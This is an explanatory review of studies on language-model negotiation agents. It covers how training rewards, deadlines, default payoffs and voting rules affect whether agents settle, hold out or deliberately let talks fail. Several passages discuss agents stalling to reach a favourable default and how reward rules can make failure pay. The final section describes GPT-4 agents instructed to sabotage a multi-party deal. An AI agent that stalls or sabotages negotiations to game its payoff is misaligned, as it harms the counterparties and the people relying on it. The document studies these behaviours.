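The deadlock was hard bargaining that failed, made worse by an agent that hadn't yet learned how far it could push. The same pattern might last much longer if the reward for no deal were high. With a no-deal reward of 0.4, the buyer would lose less by making offers that were too low, so training would correct them more weakly. Even then, one would have to check whether the buyer accepted good offers before concluding that it was stalling.

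### Learned exits and a tougher seller

When no price could suit both sides, the buyer learned to quit, but only after exploring for a while. Quitting early and running out of turns both earned a reward of zero, so the buyer had no incentive to quit sooner. An agent that times out in such a case may have already detected that no deal is possible.

The buyer then faced GPT-5.4 as a seller, which it had never met in training. The buyer reached a deal in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 played the buyer. But its average reward was 0.41, more than twice GPT-5.4's 0.18.

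(The study also gives 0.41 as the share of the surplus that the trained buyer captured in completed deals. The two numbers don't fit together, because a share of 0.41 in 75% of negotiations would give an average of only about 0.31. The share may be an average over all negotiations, including the failures.)

If the reward figure is correct, the buyer failed to reach a deal more often but still earned more overall, even though it got nothing when talks failed. A high failure rate can therefore result from a profitable bargaining style. This buyer was holding out against a tougher seller, and it had no default outcome to gain by stalling.

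### Imitation made agents hold out, and more training made them settle

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, bargained with itself. They then learned by reinforcement while bargaining against GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. Talks lasted at most ten rounds, and either side could quit at any time.

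Imitation made the 14B model hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning made it settle again. The table shows its results against GPT-4.1 in cases where a deal could benefit both sides. The average is the deal rate multiplied by the share of the surplus in completed deals, so it counts failures as zero.

| Stage of training | Seller: deals | Seller: share | Seller: average | Buyer: deals | Buyer: share | Buyer: average |
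|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97% | 39% | 0.38 | 97% | 23% | 0.23 |
| After imitation | 49% | 58% | 0.29 | 72% | 45% | 0.32 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 0.40 | 96% | 22% | 0.21 |

After imitation, the seller held out for a larger share of each deal but reached a deal only 49% of the time, and its average payoff fell from 0.38 to 0.29. Holding out was a mistake because failure was worth nothing. If a default had given the seller more than about 0.22 when talks failed, holding out would have earned it more on average than the nearly certain deals it made later, assuming GPT-4.1 behaved the same way.

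Bergemann and colleagues attribute the return to easy deals to the reward. Closing a deal can earn a positive reward, but walking away always earns zero, so training favours closing. This explanation fits the seller well, because the seller did earn more by closing.

This explanation doesn't fit the buyer. After imitation, the buyer's refusals were profitable, earning 0.32 on average compared with 0.23 before, but reinforcement learning then lowered its average to 0.21. An agent rewarded for its share of the surplus should have kept the strategy that earned more.

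The 8B model is an even worse fit. As a buyer, it closed 70% of its deals before training and 86% after imitation, but fell back to 70% after reinforcement learning. Averaged over both roles, its reward from these deals rose from about 0.21 to 0.39, then fell to 0.20.

The second stage may have mostly undone the first, since both models ended up close to where they started on most measures. One model playing both roles may also have learned a single habit of settling, which helped it as a seller and hurt it as a buyer. The results show that training can stop models from holding out, but they are weaker evidence that the no-deal reward caused this.

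### When a bad deal and no deal pay the same

The study also gave a seller zero reward for agreeing to a price below its own cost, the same as for walking away. Training therefore gave the seller little incentive to walk away rather than sell at a loss.

When no deal could suit both sides, the untrained 8B seller sold at a loss 4% of the time against GPT-4.1. This rate fell to 0.5% after imitation, then returned to 4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, an opponent the seller hadn't trained with, the rate reached 6.5%. The 14B seller almost never sold at a loss at any stage, so the reward alone doesn't explain these losses.

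The models could also earn up to 1.5 points for correct formatting and consistent behaviour, whether or not they reached a deal. These points mostly cancel out in a comparison between a deal and a failure, but a model lost 0.25 of them if it accepted a deal worse than one it had already refused.

Suppose a seller turned down 30% of the surplus, and the best it can now get is 20%. If it behaves perfectly otherwise, it earns 1.45 points in total by taking the deal and 1.5 by quitting, so it should let the talks fail, even though a deal would be better for both sides. The parties in Fershtman and Seidmann's model had a similar problem because they couldn't accept less than they had already refused.

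This is probably too rare to have changed the results much, but it shows how a rule meant to prevent careless concessions can accidentally make failure attractive. To tell whether an agent can gain from failing, one has to count everything it earns when the talks end, including points unrelated to the deal.

### Sellers for whom failure was the worst result

The four sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* were language models with between 2.3 and 31 billion effective parameters. They bargained over contracts with seven to ten terms, such as the price of a car and whether it came with a service plan. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a completed contract, depending on how good it was for the seller, and −0.3 for failing to reach a deal. Even the worst possible contract therefore scored higher than no contract.

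After nine of the twelve rounds, the seller also started to lose points, up to 0.05 by the end. A seller that let all twelve rounds pass without a deal therefore got about −0.35.

Under these rewards, most of the sellers learned to get better terms without losing deals. With the main training recipe, the 31B seller's score rose from 0.54 to 0.62, and it closed every deal before and after training. Training with three times the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, produced the same score, but the seller took 7.3 turns on average, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model. It usually proposed several terms in its first message.

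The smallest seller learned a riskier style under the main recipe. Its deal rate fell from 94% to 91%, while its average score on completed deals rose from 0.47 to 0.50. Because each failure scored −0.3, its overall score barely changed. If failures had scored zero, the same behaviour would have raised its overall score slightly.

Another version of the smallest seller was trained at ten times the main learning rate, and its failed talks look much like stalling. It repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns and made a counteroffer 95% of the time. But each of these failures lowered its score, so it wasn't aiming for them.

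The seller, trained only against GPT models, had apparently learned that stubbornness works on a certain kind of opponent. In the final test, it scored 0.11 points higher than the untrained seller against another GPT model, but no higher against Claude Sonnet 5. Its writing had also degraded, with bits of code in over 90% of its messages, so some of its repetition may just be damage from training too fast.

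The next table scores three versions of this seller again as if failure had paid more, without changing anything they did.

| 2.3B seller | Deals | Score when failure pays −0.3 | If it paid 0 | If it paid 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Three times the main learning rate | 95% | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Ten times the main learning rate | 88% | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

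With the actual penalty for failure, the stubborn seller's lead over the more careful one is small and could be due to chance. If the reward for failure were 0.4, its lead would be about 0.06. Sellers trained with that reward would probably behave differently, but the comparison shows which style the reward would favour.

The sellers didn't learn to wait for the deadline either. Between 4% and 20% of the untrained sellers' deals came at turn 16 or later, and training usually changed this share by only a few percentage points up or down, except for the stubborn seller, whose share rose by 13 points. The sellers' instructions never mentioned the 24-turn limit, although in the final test they could see the turn number. From turn 16, the instructions also urged both sides to converge.

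The time limit can easily distort results. An early fault in the test software gave sellers only half the time they had trained with and hid their written messages from the buyers. Fixing this and some wrong sampling settings changed some scores by up to 0.4, far more than any effect of training. The faults occurred together, so the shorter time limit may have caused only part of the change.

### What each design can reveal

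The three studies put failure at different places among the possible results, which matters more for stalling than the differences between their models.

| Study | No-deal reward | What the agent knew about the clock | Opponent in training | Deals after training | What the design can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | 0, equal to the worst affordable deal | Instructions gave the six-turn limit | A copy of the untrained model as seller | 92%, or 75% against GPT-5.4 | Hard bargaining and sensible exits |
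| Bergemann and colleagues | 0 for the deal itself, plus points for format and consistency | Could count rounds; the outline of the instructions doesn't mention the ten-round limit | GPT-4.1 | 14B: 99% as seller, 96% as buyer | Whether holding out survives when failure pays little |
| *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* | −0.3, below the worst contract | No limit in the instructions; turn number visible in the final test | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | 88% to 100% | Hard bargaining when failure is costly |

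A study of stalling would need two groups of agents trained the same way except for the reward they get when no deal is reached. One group would receive a higher reward for failing to agree than for the deals it can usually get.

### An opponent that can't learn

In all three studies, the opponent was a model that didn't change during training. This makes learning easier. Garrido-Merchán explains that an agent facing a fixed opponent has an ordinary single-agent problem, while agents that learn at the same time keep changing each other's problem.

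A fixed opponent would also make stalling look more common than it might otherwise be. Suppose the default gives A 60 and B 10. If B is a fixed model that never offers A more than 50, training will teach A to let the time run out. But B could have offered 65 and kept 35, which is much better than 10. If B were learning too, training would strongly favor such offers.

B might not learn to offer 65 in time. If A has already learned to refuse everything, it will refuse B's first offer of 65 too, and B will get no sign that this offer was better than the others. They could then keep timing out even though both would prefer a deal. To avoid this, A must keep accepting some offers while B experiments, so the result may depend on which of them learns faster.

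## How do prompted language models handle deadlines and defaults?

Prompted language models can run out of time without accepting a good offer. In one experiment, a model reached a deal in 4% of its negotiations under a time limit, but in at least 98% under a limit on the number of messages. The timeouts look like stalling, although the model gained nothing from them.

### A hiring negotiation against the clock

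In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model play a personnel manager and a job candidate. They bargained over seven terms, including salary, start date, location and vacation. Each copy had a private table showing how many points every option was worth.

Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree. For each message, the software deducted the time it would take to say it aloud at 150 words a minute. The agents were given this rule and the total time, but no clock. In a second version, each message came with the number of seconds left.

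The first model tested was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. It played 100 negotiations under each condition.

| Time limit | Deals without updates | Deals with updates |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

The updates hardly changed what the agents offered. In both versions, first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, and the conversations were about equally long. But with updates, the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were more than six times as high.

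Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages. The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, even with five messages. Against the clock and without updates, pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average and usually failed to reach a deal. So most pairs probably had enough messages to reach one, but didn't use them to do so.

### Why these timeouts weren't stalling

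If they made no deal, the manager could hire someone else and the candidate could take another job. Each of these alternatives (BATNAs) was worth 4,500 points. Many deals gave both sides far more points. For example, they could agree on a $39,000 salary, a job in Albuquerque, a start on 1 August, ten days of vacation, the largest training budget, a salary review after one month and insurance from the first day. This package is worth 9,600 points to the manager and 14,200 to the candidate, according to the tables in the instructions.

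An agent could also take the 4,500 points in any message, so they were an outside option and gave it no reason to wait. The instructions don't specify how many points an agent gets after a timeout. If it gets 4,500, waiting is no better than quitting at once, and if it gets nothing, waiting is worse.

Giving the agents more time also solved the problem, which it wouldn't do if they were stalling. In a version without the simulated speech, agents that got no updates closed 1% of negotiations when given 30 seconds, 83% when given 60 seconds, and nearly all when given two minutes or more.

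The model could also walk away on purpose. Five of the negotiations with a message limit ended without a deal, and in all five an agent took its BATNA before the messages ran out.

### Countdowns, reminders and mental arithmetic

These results don't show whether the model failed to track the time or tracked it but didn't act on it. Sehgal and colleagues tried several other prompts to find out.

One attached a note to every message telling the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act urgently. The note didn't give the time left, yet it produced more deals than the countdown. The agents may have just obeyed an instruction to hurry, but the result shows that an exact countdown isn't necessary.

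Another prompt repeated the total time limit with every message. A third told the agents to estimate the time left by counting the words exchanged. The next table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each row has its own comparison figures because results drifted between batches.

| Model | Added prompt | Without it | With it | Countdown instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeat the total limit | 2% | 7% | 23% |
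| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Estimate the time left | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | Repeat the total limit | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | Estimate the time left | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeat the total limit | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | Estimate the time left | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently estimate the time well enough to negotiate, but it rarely did so unless told to. Telling GPT-5-mini to estimate the time made it close fewer negotiations. Without simulated speech, its closing rate fell from 95–98% to 21–60%.

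### Agents that talk or think for too long

The share of negotiations that ended in a deal varied widely across the ten model versions in the study. GPT-4.1 did best, closing 45% of negotiations without updates and 72% with them. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off closed about 31% either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never closed a deal without updates and closed at most 4% with them.

Long messages may explain much of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning wrote about 208 words per message, which takes 83 seconds to say, and its negotiations lasted only about three messages, very few for settling seven terms. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that weak negotiating skill held it back, but it is hard to tell from so few messages. GPT-5.1 (a different version from the chat model) had the same problem and closed at most 3% of its negotiations.

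GPT-5 wrote shorter messages but produced about 1,800 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning before each one. It sent only two or three messages per negotiation. The delay came from a model setting, but someone who saw only the transcript might suspect the model of stalling, as the companies did in the factory negotiation.

In a second, harder negotiation over an animator's job, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached no deals without updates and reached deals in at most 5% of negotiations with them. Each side's BATNA was higher, at 9,000 points, but other terms also differed, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the BATNA alone.

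### Slow agreement in a supply chain

Most prompted models reach a deal if they have enough rounds. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller who makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer who resells it for 60 bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. They have ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

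In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time, after 2.98 rounds on average. Fully rational parties would need only 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer went first, its offer would reveal the demand and the seller would accept. If the seller went first, a buyer with high demand would accept at once, and a buyer with low demand would make a counteroffer that the seller would accept in round two.

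The models were slower partly because their opening offers didn't sort buyers in this way. Sellers tended to open with about 60 units, halfway between high and low demand, then haggled from there.

The agents' contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But under the agents' instructions, each round of delay reduced a deal's value, with discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9. After this discounting, the agents lost 34% of the possible surplus, ranging from 25% when both sides were patient to 39% when the buyer was very impatient. The abstract gives a range of 21% to 34%. Delay alone caused a loss of about 20% with a factor of 0.9 and 48% with a factor of 0.7.

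The strongest models took the longest, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest group, but they found better contracts. Before discounting, they captured 99% of the possible surplus, while the weakest group captured 91%. After discounting, both groups captured about 65%, because the discount for the extra rounds roughly offset the gain from better contracts.

When Liang and Xu removed discounting from both the instructions and the payoffs, the average negotiation between otherwise patient agents grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds. The contracts were about as efficient as before. The agents therefore responded sensibly when delay no longer reduced their payoffs, but they still settled long before round ten, and they had good reason to settle because the default was zero.

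### Does waiting win better terms?

Holding out sometimes seems to raise a model's profit. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took 2.46 rounds and earned $931 on average. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5-mini took 2.03 rounds as the seller and earned $680. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's higher profit to its willingness to hold out.

Whether the extra 0.43 rounds were worth it depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, the delay would reduce the $931 to about $890, still much more than $680, but at 0.4 it would reduce it to about $630. The comparison also changes the model along with the delay, so GPT-5.2 may have earned more because it negotiates better in other ways.

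Bargaining slowly isn't enough to win a large share of the surplus. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds when it bargained with a copy of itself, the most of any model, but it kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against the best models from the other two companies.

The patience written into the prompt mattered more. Buyers got 40% of the surplus when they were impatient and the seller was patient, and 71% when they were patient and the seller was impatient. Theory predicts about 13% and 91%, so the buyers' share shifted in the predicted direction, but only by about 40% of the predicted amount.

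An agent's owner can also put a discount factor in the prompt that differs from the owner's real one. Liang and Xu tested this by showing both agents the number in the prompt. When the owner's real factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers if the prompt gave the true figure, but five of the nine did better as buyers if it understated their patience. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt gave 0.9. An owner can therefore gain by making an agent act more patient than the owner is, but the best setting depends on the model and its role.

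### Refusing a bad deal

An agent can't stall successfully if it accepts any deal it can get, so the simplest check is whether it refuses deals that are worse for it than reaching no deal.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models haggle over a price with a program that followed fixed rules. In 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no price could suit both. Because the program never went beyond its own limit, a deal was possible only if the model agreed to a loss. Twelve models never did, and the other did so once.

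When a worthwhile deal existed, all but one of the models reached it more than 93% of the time. The older GPT-4o-mini did so only 52% of the time. Its failures came from poor bargaining, since it got nothing when talks failed, and a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room to concede with each offer earned twice as much.

Models with similar agreement rates can bargain very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 bargained much harder than Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and still reached a deal in 99.3% of the feasible cases, compared with 99.9% for Doubao. Claude won 69% of the available surplus and Doubao won 52%.

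In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of models, and many did worse. In one case, a buyer wants full freedom to use a site and the seller insists on preserving its current use, so no price can satisfy both. Of 232 models, 83 failed to walk away in at least one of six attempts.

The later tests in PieArena come closer to a real default. After six rounds without a deal, each side gets its BATNA, although neither knows what the other's is worth. The 13 finalists accepted deals worse than their BATNA in at most 5% of cases, but Zhu and colleagues had already excluded models that failed a test of this. They suggest that the remaining lapses may come from a "deal-closing bias". An extra planning step didn't always help. In negotiations with several terms, the share of GPT-4.1's deals that were at least as good as its BATNA fell from 97% to 90% when this step was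 added.

Between 4% and 21% of these negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the model. This doesn't show that any negotiator preferred the default, because the cases differed in more than the BATNA.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Steering talks toward failure takes more skill than refusing everything, because an agent has to know what the other side wants and act on it.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate over a car. The contract had ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

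Telling the seller what the buyer wanted mainly helped the buyer. On a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for the best possible contract, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of the gain one would expect from better information.

In their written reasoning, the sellers usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but they then moved their offers toward those priorities without asking for enough in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much each side cared about price did.

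Negotiations also failed more often when only the seller had the information (22%) than when neither side had it (13%). With 100 negotiations in each group, this difference could be due to chance. If the average scores cover only completed deals, as those in a follow-up experiment do, counting failures as zero would eliminate the buyer's gain as well.

Cosentino and colleagues' agents had no reason to stall, because the walk-away payoff was equal to that of the worst contract the rules allowed. When agents had to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer, their contracts were no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. A model that bargains like this could still stall by refusing every offer, but it would probably be bad at steering the negotiation.

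### Changing the BATNA while the deals stay the same

A more direct test is to give a model a better alternative and see whether it behaves differently. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with a house sale in *LLM Rationalis?*. In all six scenarios, the seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The scenarios gave one or both sides either a strong BATNA and little time pressure or a weak BATNA and a lot of time pressure.

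The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, when one side was strong or weak and the other was neutral. Each model bargained with a copy of itself and had details of the house and its neighbourhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
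| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Strong sellers should get higher prices than weak ones, and strong buyers should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices changed in the expected direction, and only when it was the buyer. Two models settled at the same price every time, and o4-mini got worse terms when it was stronger.

These models seem to have ignored their BATNA when setting a price. But the instructions also gave each side a fixed price limit, which a real improvement in its BATNA would normally have changed. A model that stuck to the limit was following at least one of its instructions. The BATNA and the time pressure always changed together, so a response to one could have hidden a response to the other. All four models are small, and stronger ones may handle the conflict between the limit and the BATNA better.

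The results concern prices, so they don't show whether a better BATNA makes talks fail more often. But they suggest that mentioning a favourable default in the prompt may not be enough to make an agent react to it, which is a problem for anyone testing stalling.

### Are the models too agreeable to stall?

One explanation for the high agreement rates is that training language models to be helpful also makes them agreeable, and an agreeable agent is unlikely to stall deliberately.

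A high agreement rate alone is weak evidence that a model is eager to please, because a ruthless negotiator should also nearly always agree if failure pays nothing. Bad agreements are better evidence. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest group of models signed contracts that lost money for at least one side in 19% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The middle group did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. However, most of the weakest group's losses came from buyers who overestimated their revenue, which could be bad arithmetic rather than eagerness to please.

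Friendly language seems to affect the models. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, all 13 models won less surplus when the program's messages gave useful hints about its attitude than when they didn't. Warm messages led the models to concede too much.

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other 182,812 times. Shah and colleagues report that agents that came across as warm reached agreements more often. An agent's agreeableness therefore depends partly on its prompt, and an owner could ask for a colder one. Agreement does not depend entirely on pleasant conversation, since the agreement rate fell only from 98.9% to 96.4% when Liang and Xu restricted negotiation to numerical offers.

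The other explanation is that the models haven't stalled because nobody has given them a good enough reason to. Strong models refuse deals that are worse than failing, so they are willing to end talks without agreement. They also work well within a limit set as a number of messages, and they take more rounds when waiting has no penalty. An agent that can do these things has most of the abilities it needs to wait for a favourable default.

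Agreeableness explains the weaker models' behavior fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for strong models that refuse every losing deal. It is less clear whether those strong models would also stall on purpose, because failure was rarely better for them than the deals they could get.

A small change to the hiring negotiation would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the agents have nine messages, and if they use all nine without a deal, the manager gets 12,000 points and the candidate still gets 4,500. The package with the $39,000 salary in Albuquerque, worth 9,600 points to the manager, would then be worse for the manager than no deal. But changing the salary to $30,000 and the location to Los Angeles would give the manager 13,400 points and the candidate 10,400. An overly agreeable manager would accept the first package, while a good negotiator would hold out for the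 second. A manager that refused the first package, never proposed anything like the second and let the messages run out would look much more like a staller.

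## What happens when AI agents vote and a default follows failure?

When two parties negotiate, either can bring about the default by refusing every offer. In a larger group, whether one party can do this depends on the voting rule. Suppose a third party, C, joins A and B to divide the 100 units. They vote on a single offer, and if it fails, A gets 60 and B and C get 10 each.

If all three agents have to approve the offer, A can impose the default by voting no. Under majority rule, B and C can pass an offer without A. B can offer C 11 units and keep 89, and the offer passes by two votes to one. A gets nothing, even though it would have received 60 if the talks had failed.

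Say each party has an equal chance of making the offer, and whoever makes it pays for the votes it needs as cheaply as possible. Their average payoffs are then:

| Voting rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Majority | 30 | 35 | 35 |

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, proved a more general version in which a failed offer may lead to another round. Under unanimity, each party can expect its default payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. Under majority rule, the party with the best default never does best, because the others would have to offer it more to win its vote, so they leave it out.

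In another experiment, groups of three people divided 100 tokens. Most proposals passed at once under majority rule, but they very often failed under unanimity, especially when the defaults differed. Theory predicts immediate agreement under both rules. Some people clearly lost money by voting no, so frequent vetoes aren't good evidence that anyone preferred the default.

### An offer that is sure to fail

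An agenda setter can bring about the default without a veto. Suppose A chooses which offer goes to a vote, and the rules allow only two splits among A, B and C: 55/25/20 or 90/5/5. The first would pass but give A less than its default of 60. A therefore proposes the second, B and C vote it down, and A gets the default.

The standard model of agenda setting comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). An official who wants the largest possible budget makes one proposal to the voters, and a budget fixed by law takes effect if they reject it. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. This voter will accept anything up to 200 if the default is 0, but only up to 120 if the default is 80. The official therefore has more power when the default is worse for the voters.

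If the default is 130, the voter will reject any increase, so the official's best option is to keep the 130. An official who has to propose something can propose 150, lose the vote and still get 130. Romer and Rosenthal point to Oregon, where school boards could levy a certain amount without a vote. That amount grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, so some boards had a much better default than others.

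The default matters less if the setter can keep making proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a process in which each proposal that passes becomes the default for the next vote. Under fairly broad conditions, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default, so it gains nothing from making an offer that fails.

### Bad offers and sound vetoes

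AI agents can also make offers that are sure to fail even when they have nothing to gain from failure. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. The proposer saw all the payoffs and knew it needed three yes votes. Before the proposer made its only offer, the representative that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly ask for a different one.

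These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Default | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting party voted no because the offer would have lost its group nine points, and everyone got the default. The proposer got 41 points. It would have got 51 from the plan it was asked for, or 57 from the other compromise, which would also have left both other parties better off than the default.

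The hold-out inequality implies that demanding 77 instead of a safe 57 makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is above 44%. The proposer had no reason to expect that, because it could see that the requesting party would get 33 by voting yes and 42 by voting no.

The proposer wasn't stalling, because the default was its worst result in this and every other game of the experiment. It could also have put the default to a vote, but never did in 120 offers. It seems to have picked the plan with the highest payoff for its own group without working out whether it could pass.

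Ali ran each of 60 games twice, once with a proposer that saw how many groups would gain from each plan and once with a copy that didn't. The parties reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 31 games when the proposer saw these counts and in 6 when it didn't, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (margin of error 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games they reached one only with the counts, and in one game only without them.

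Two of the four plans in each game were good for everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them in about 30 games. With the counts, the proposer therefore improved only to the level of chance. In all 60 games, the requesting party asked for a plan that was good for everyone, so the proposer would have done far better by always offering the requested plan.

The voting was much better than the proposing. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party facing a loss vetoed all 83 of the others. But Ali chose this model partly because it rejected every offer that meant a loss in a screening test, and the instructions told voters exactly what their own group would get with and without the deal. Other models might vote less reliably.

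A small change to the payoffs, raising the proposer's default from 41 to 60, would give it a reason to steer, because both compromises would leave it worse off than the default. It should then offer the plan worth 77, since it gets 60 even if the others reject it. But it made that same offer when the default was 41, so one game with the higher default couldn't show whether the model was steering or just proposing badly. Comparing the two defaults might not help much with this model either, because without the counts it already made a harmful offer in 54 of 60 games.

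### Majority and unanimity with the same model

Ali also used GPT-4.1 to compare the voting rules. In 12 games with conflicting interests, only one of eight plans was good for all three groups. The model played each game twice under each rule, once with the parties' messages visible and once without.

| Rule | Deals passed | Deals that cost one group points | Ended in the default |
|---|---|---|---|
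| Majority | 15 of 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | 0 | 22 |

Unanimity protected the group that would have lost out, but it led to the default almost every time. The agents' proposals were again the problem, because the two other representatives could make counteroffers under unanimity but didn't suggest the one good compromise in any of 24 attempts. When all three groups liked the same plan, their representatives passed it every time under both rules, so the model had no general tendency to vote no.

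Ali then replayed the 12 unanimous games up to the final offer. With the usual instructions, the proposer chose the compromise once. When Ali showed it how many groups gained from each plan and told it to assume that voters would oppose a loss, it chose the compromise nine times. Ali did not put these offers to a vote. The model could evidently find the compromise but seldom evaluated the plans from the voters' side.

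### When voters can't check the offer

The voters in these games knew what each offer was worth to them, but an agent voting on a long contract may not. If it doesn't, vetoing even a good offer can be rational. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), the economists Ali, Mihm and Siga study a proposer who privately knows several possible policies and offers one to a voter. The default is worth 0 to both.

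In their example, a policy worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the voter, and x averages 1. A policy picked at random is therefore good for the voter on average. But a proposer who can choose will pick the policy with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, and the voter still gains a little. With four, it averages 2.08, so a voter who can't check the offer should reject it.

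Suppose there are eight policies and the voter has a 25% chance of being able to check. The proposer then offers something good for both sides 84% of the time, because the voter might catch a greedy offer. The voter still approves only 34% of all offers. Both would gain if the proposer could credibly promise to offer only policies that help the voter, but it has no way to do so.

Here the default usually takes effect, although neither side wants it. A group of AI agents could fail to agree for the same reason. Someone who later found that the rejected offers were good might then wrongly blame the voters for stalling.

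### Agents told to prevent a deal

An older experiment did give one agent a reason to want failure. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six copies of GPT-4 negotiated over a building project, with five issues and 720 possible deals. After 24 rounds, the company behind the project made a final offer, which passed only if it met the minimum demands of at least five parties, including the company and the project's funder.

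In some games, one of the other parties was a saboteur. It would score more than 100 points if the talks failed, and no deal could give it more than 100.

| Version | Games ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| All parties willing to compromise | 81% |
| One ordinary party greedy | 57% |
| The company greedy | 27% |
| Saboteur that chose its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

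Deals were about as rare with a greedy party as with a saboteur, even though the greedy party wanted a deal. The company's greed did the most damage, which makes sense because the company alone chose the final offer.

The saboteur's effect is hard to measure. The saboteur had no veto, but a deal had to satisfy all five other parties, while the ordinary game allowed any one of four parties to be left unsatisfied. The saboteur version therefore had fewer acceptable deals, and some of the drop from 81% might have occurred even if the saboteur had stayed silent. With about 20 games per version, the drop could also be due to chance.

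Besides an incentive, the saboteur also had instructions to sabotage the talks, or at least get a high score if they seemed likely to succeed. The instructions included a suggestion to isolate one party by pushing for deals that it would oppose. An agent's obedience to such instructions doesn't show that it would choose sabotage based on the payoffs alone. A preference learned through training would differ from both an incentive and an instruction, because it could affect an agent even if its owner had asked it to seek a deal.

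García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the games with newer models, including GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3. They found that the software, not the agents, determined the votes. It counted a yes whenever the offer met a party's minimum, so the other parties could affect the result only by persuading the company.

Persuasion seems to have mattered little. When GPT-4o Mini played the company without hearing from anyone else, it found an acceptable deal in 80% to 90% of games, compared with 80% after a full negotiation. It could guess what the others wanted from the public description of the project. García and colleagues think this is probably why the saboteur made little difference, though they ran only ten games per model.

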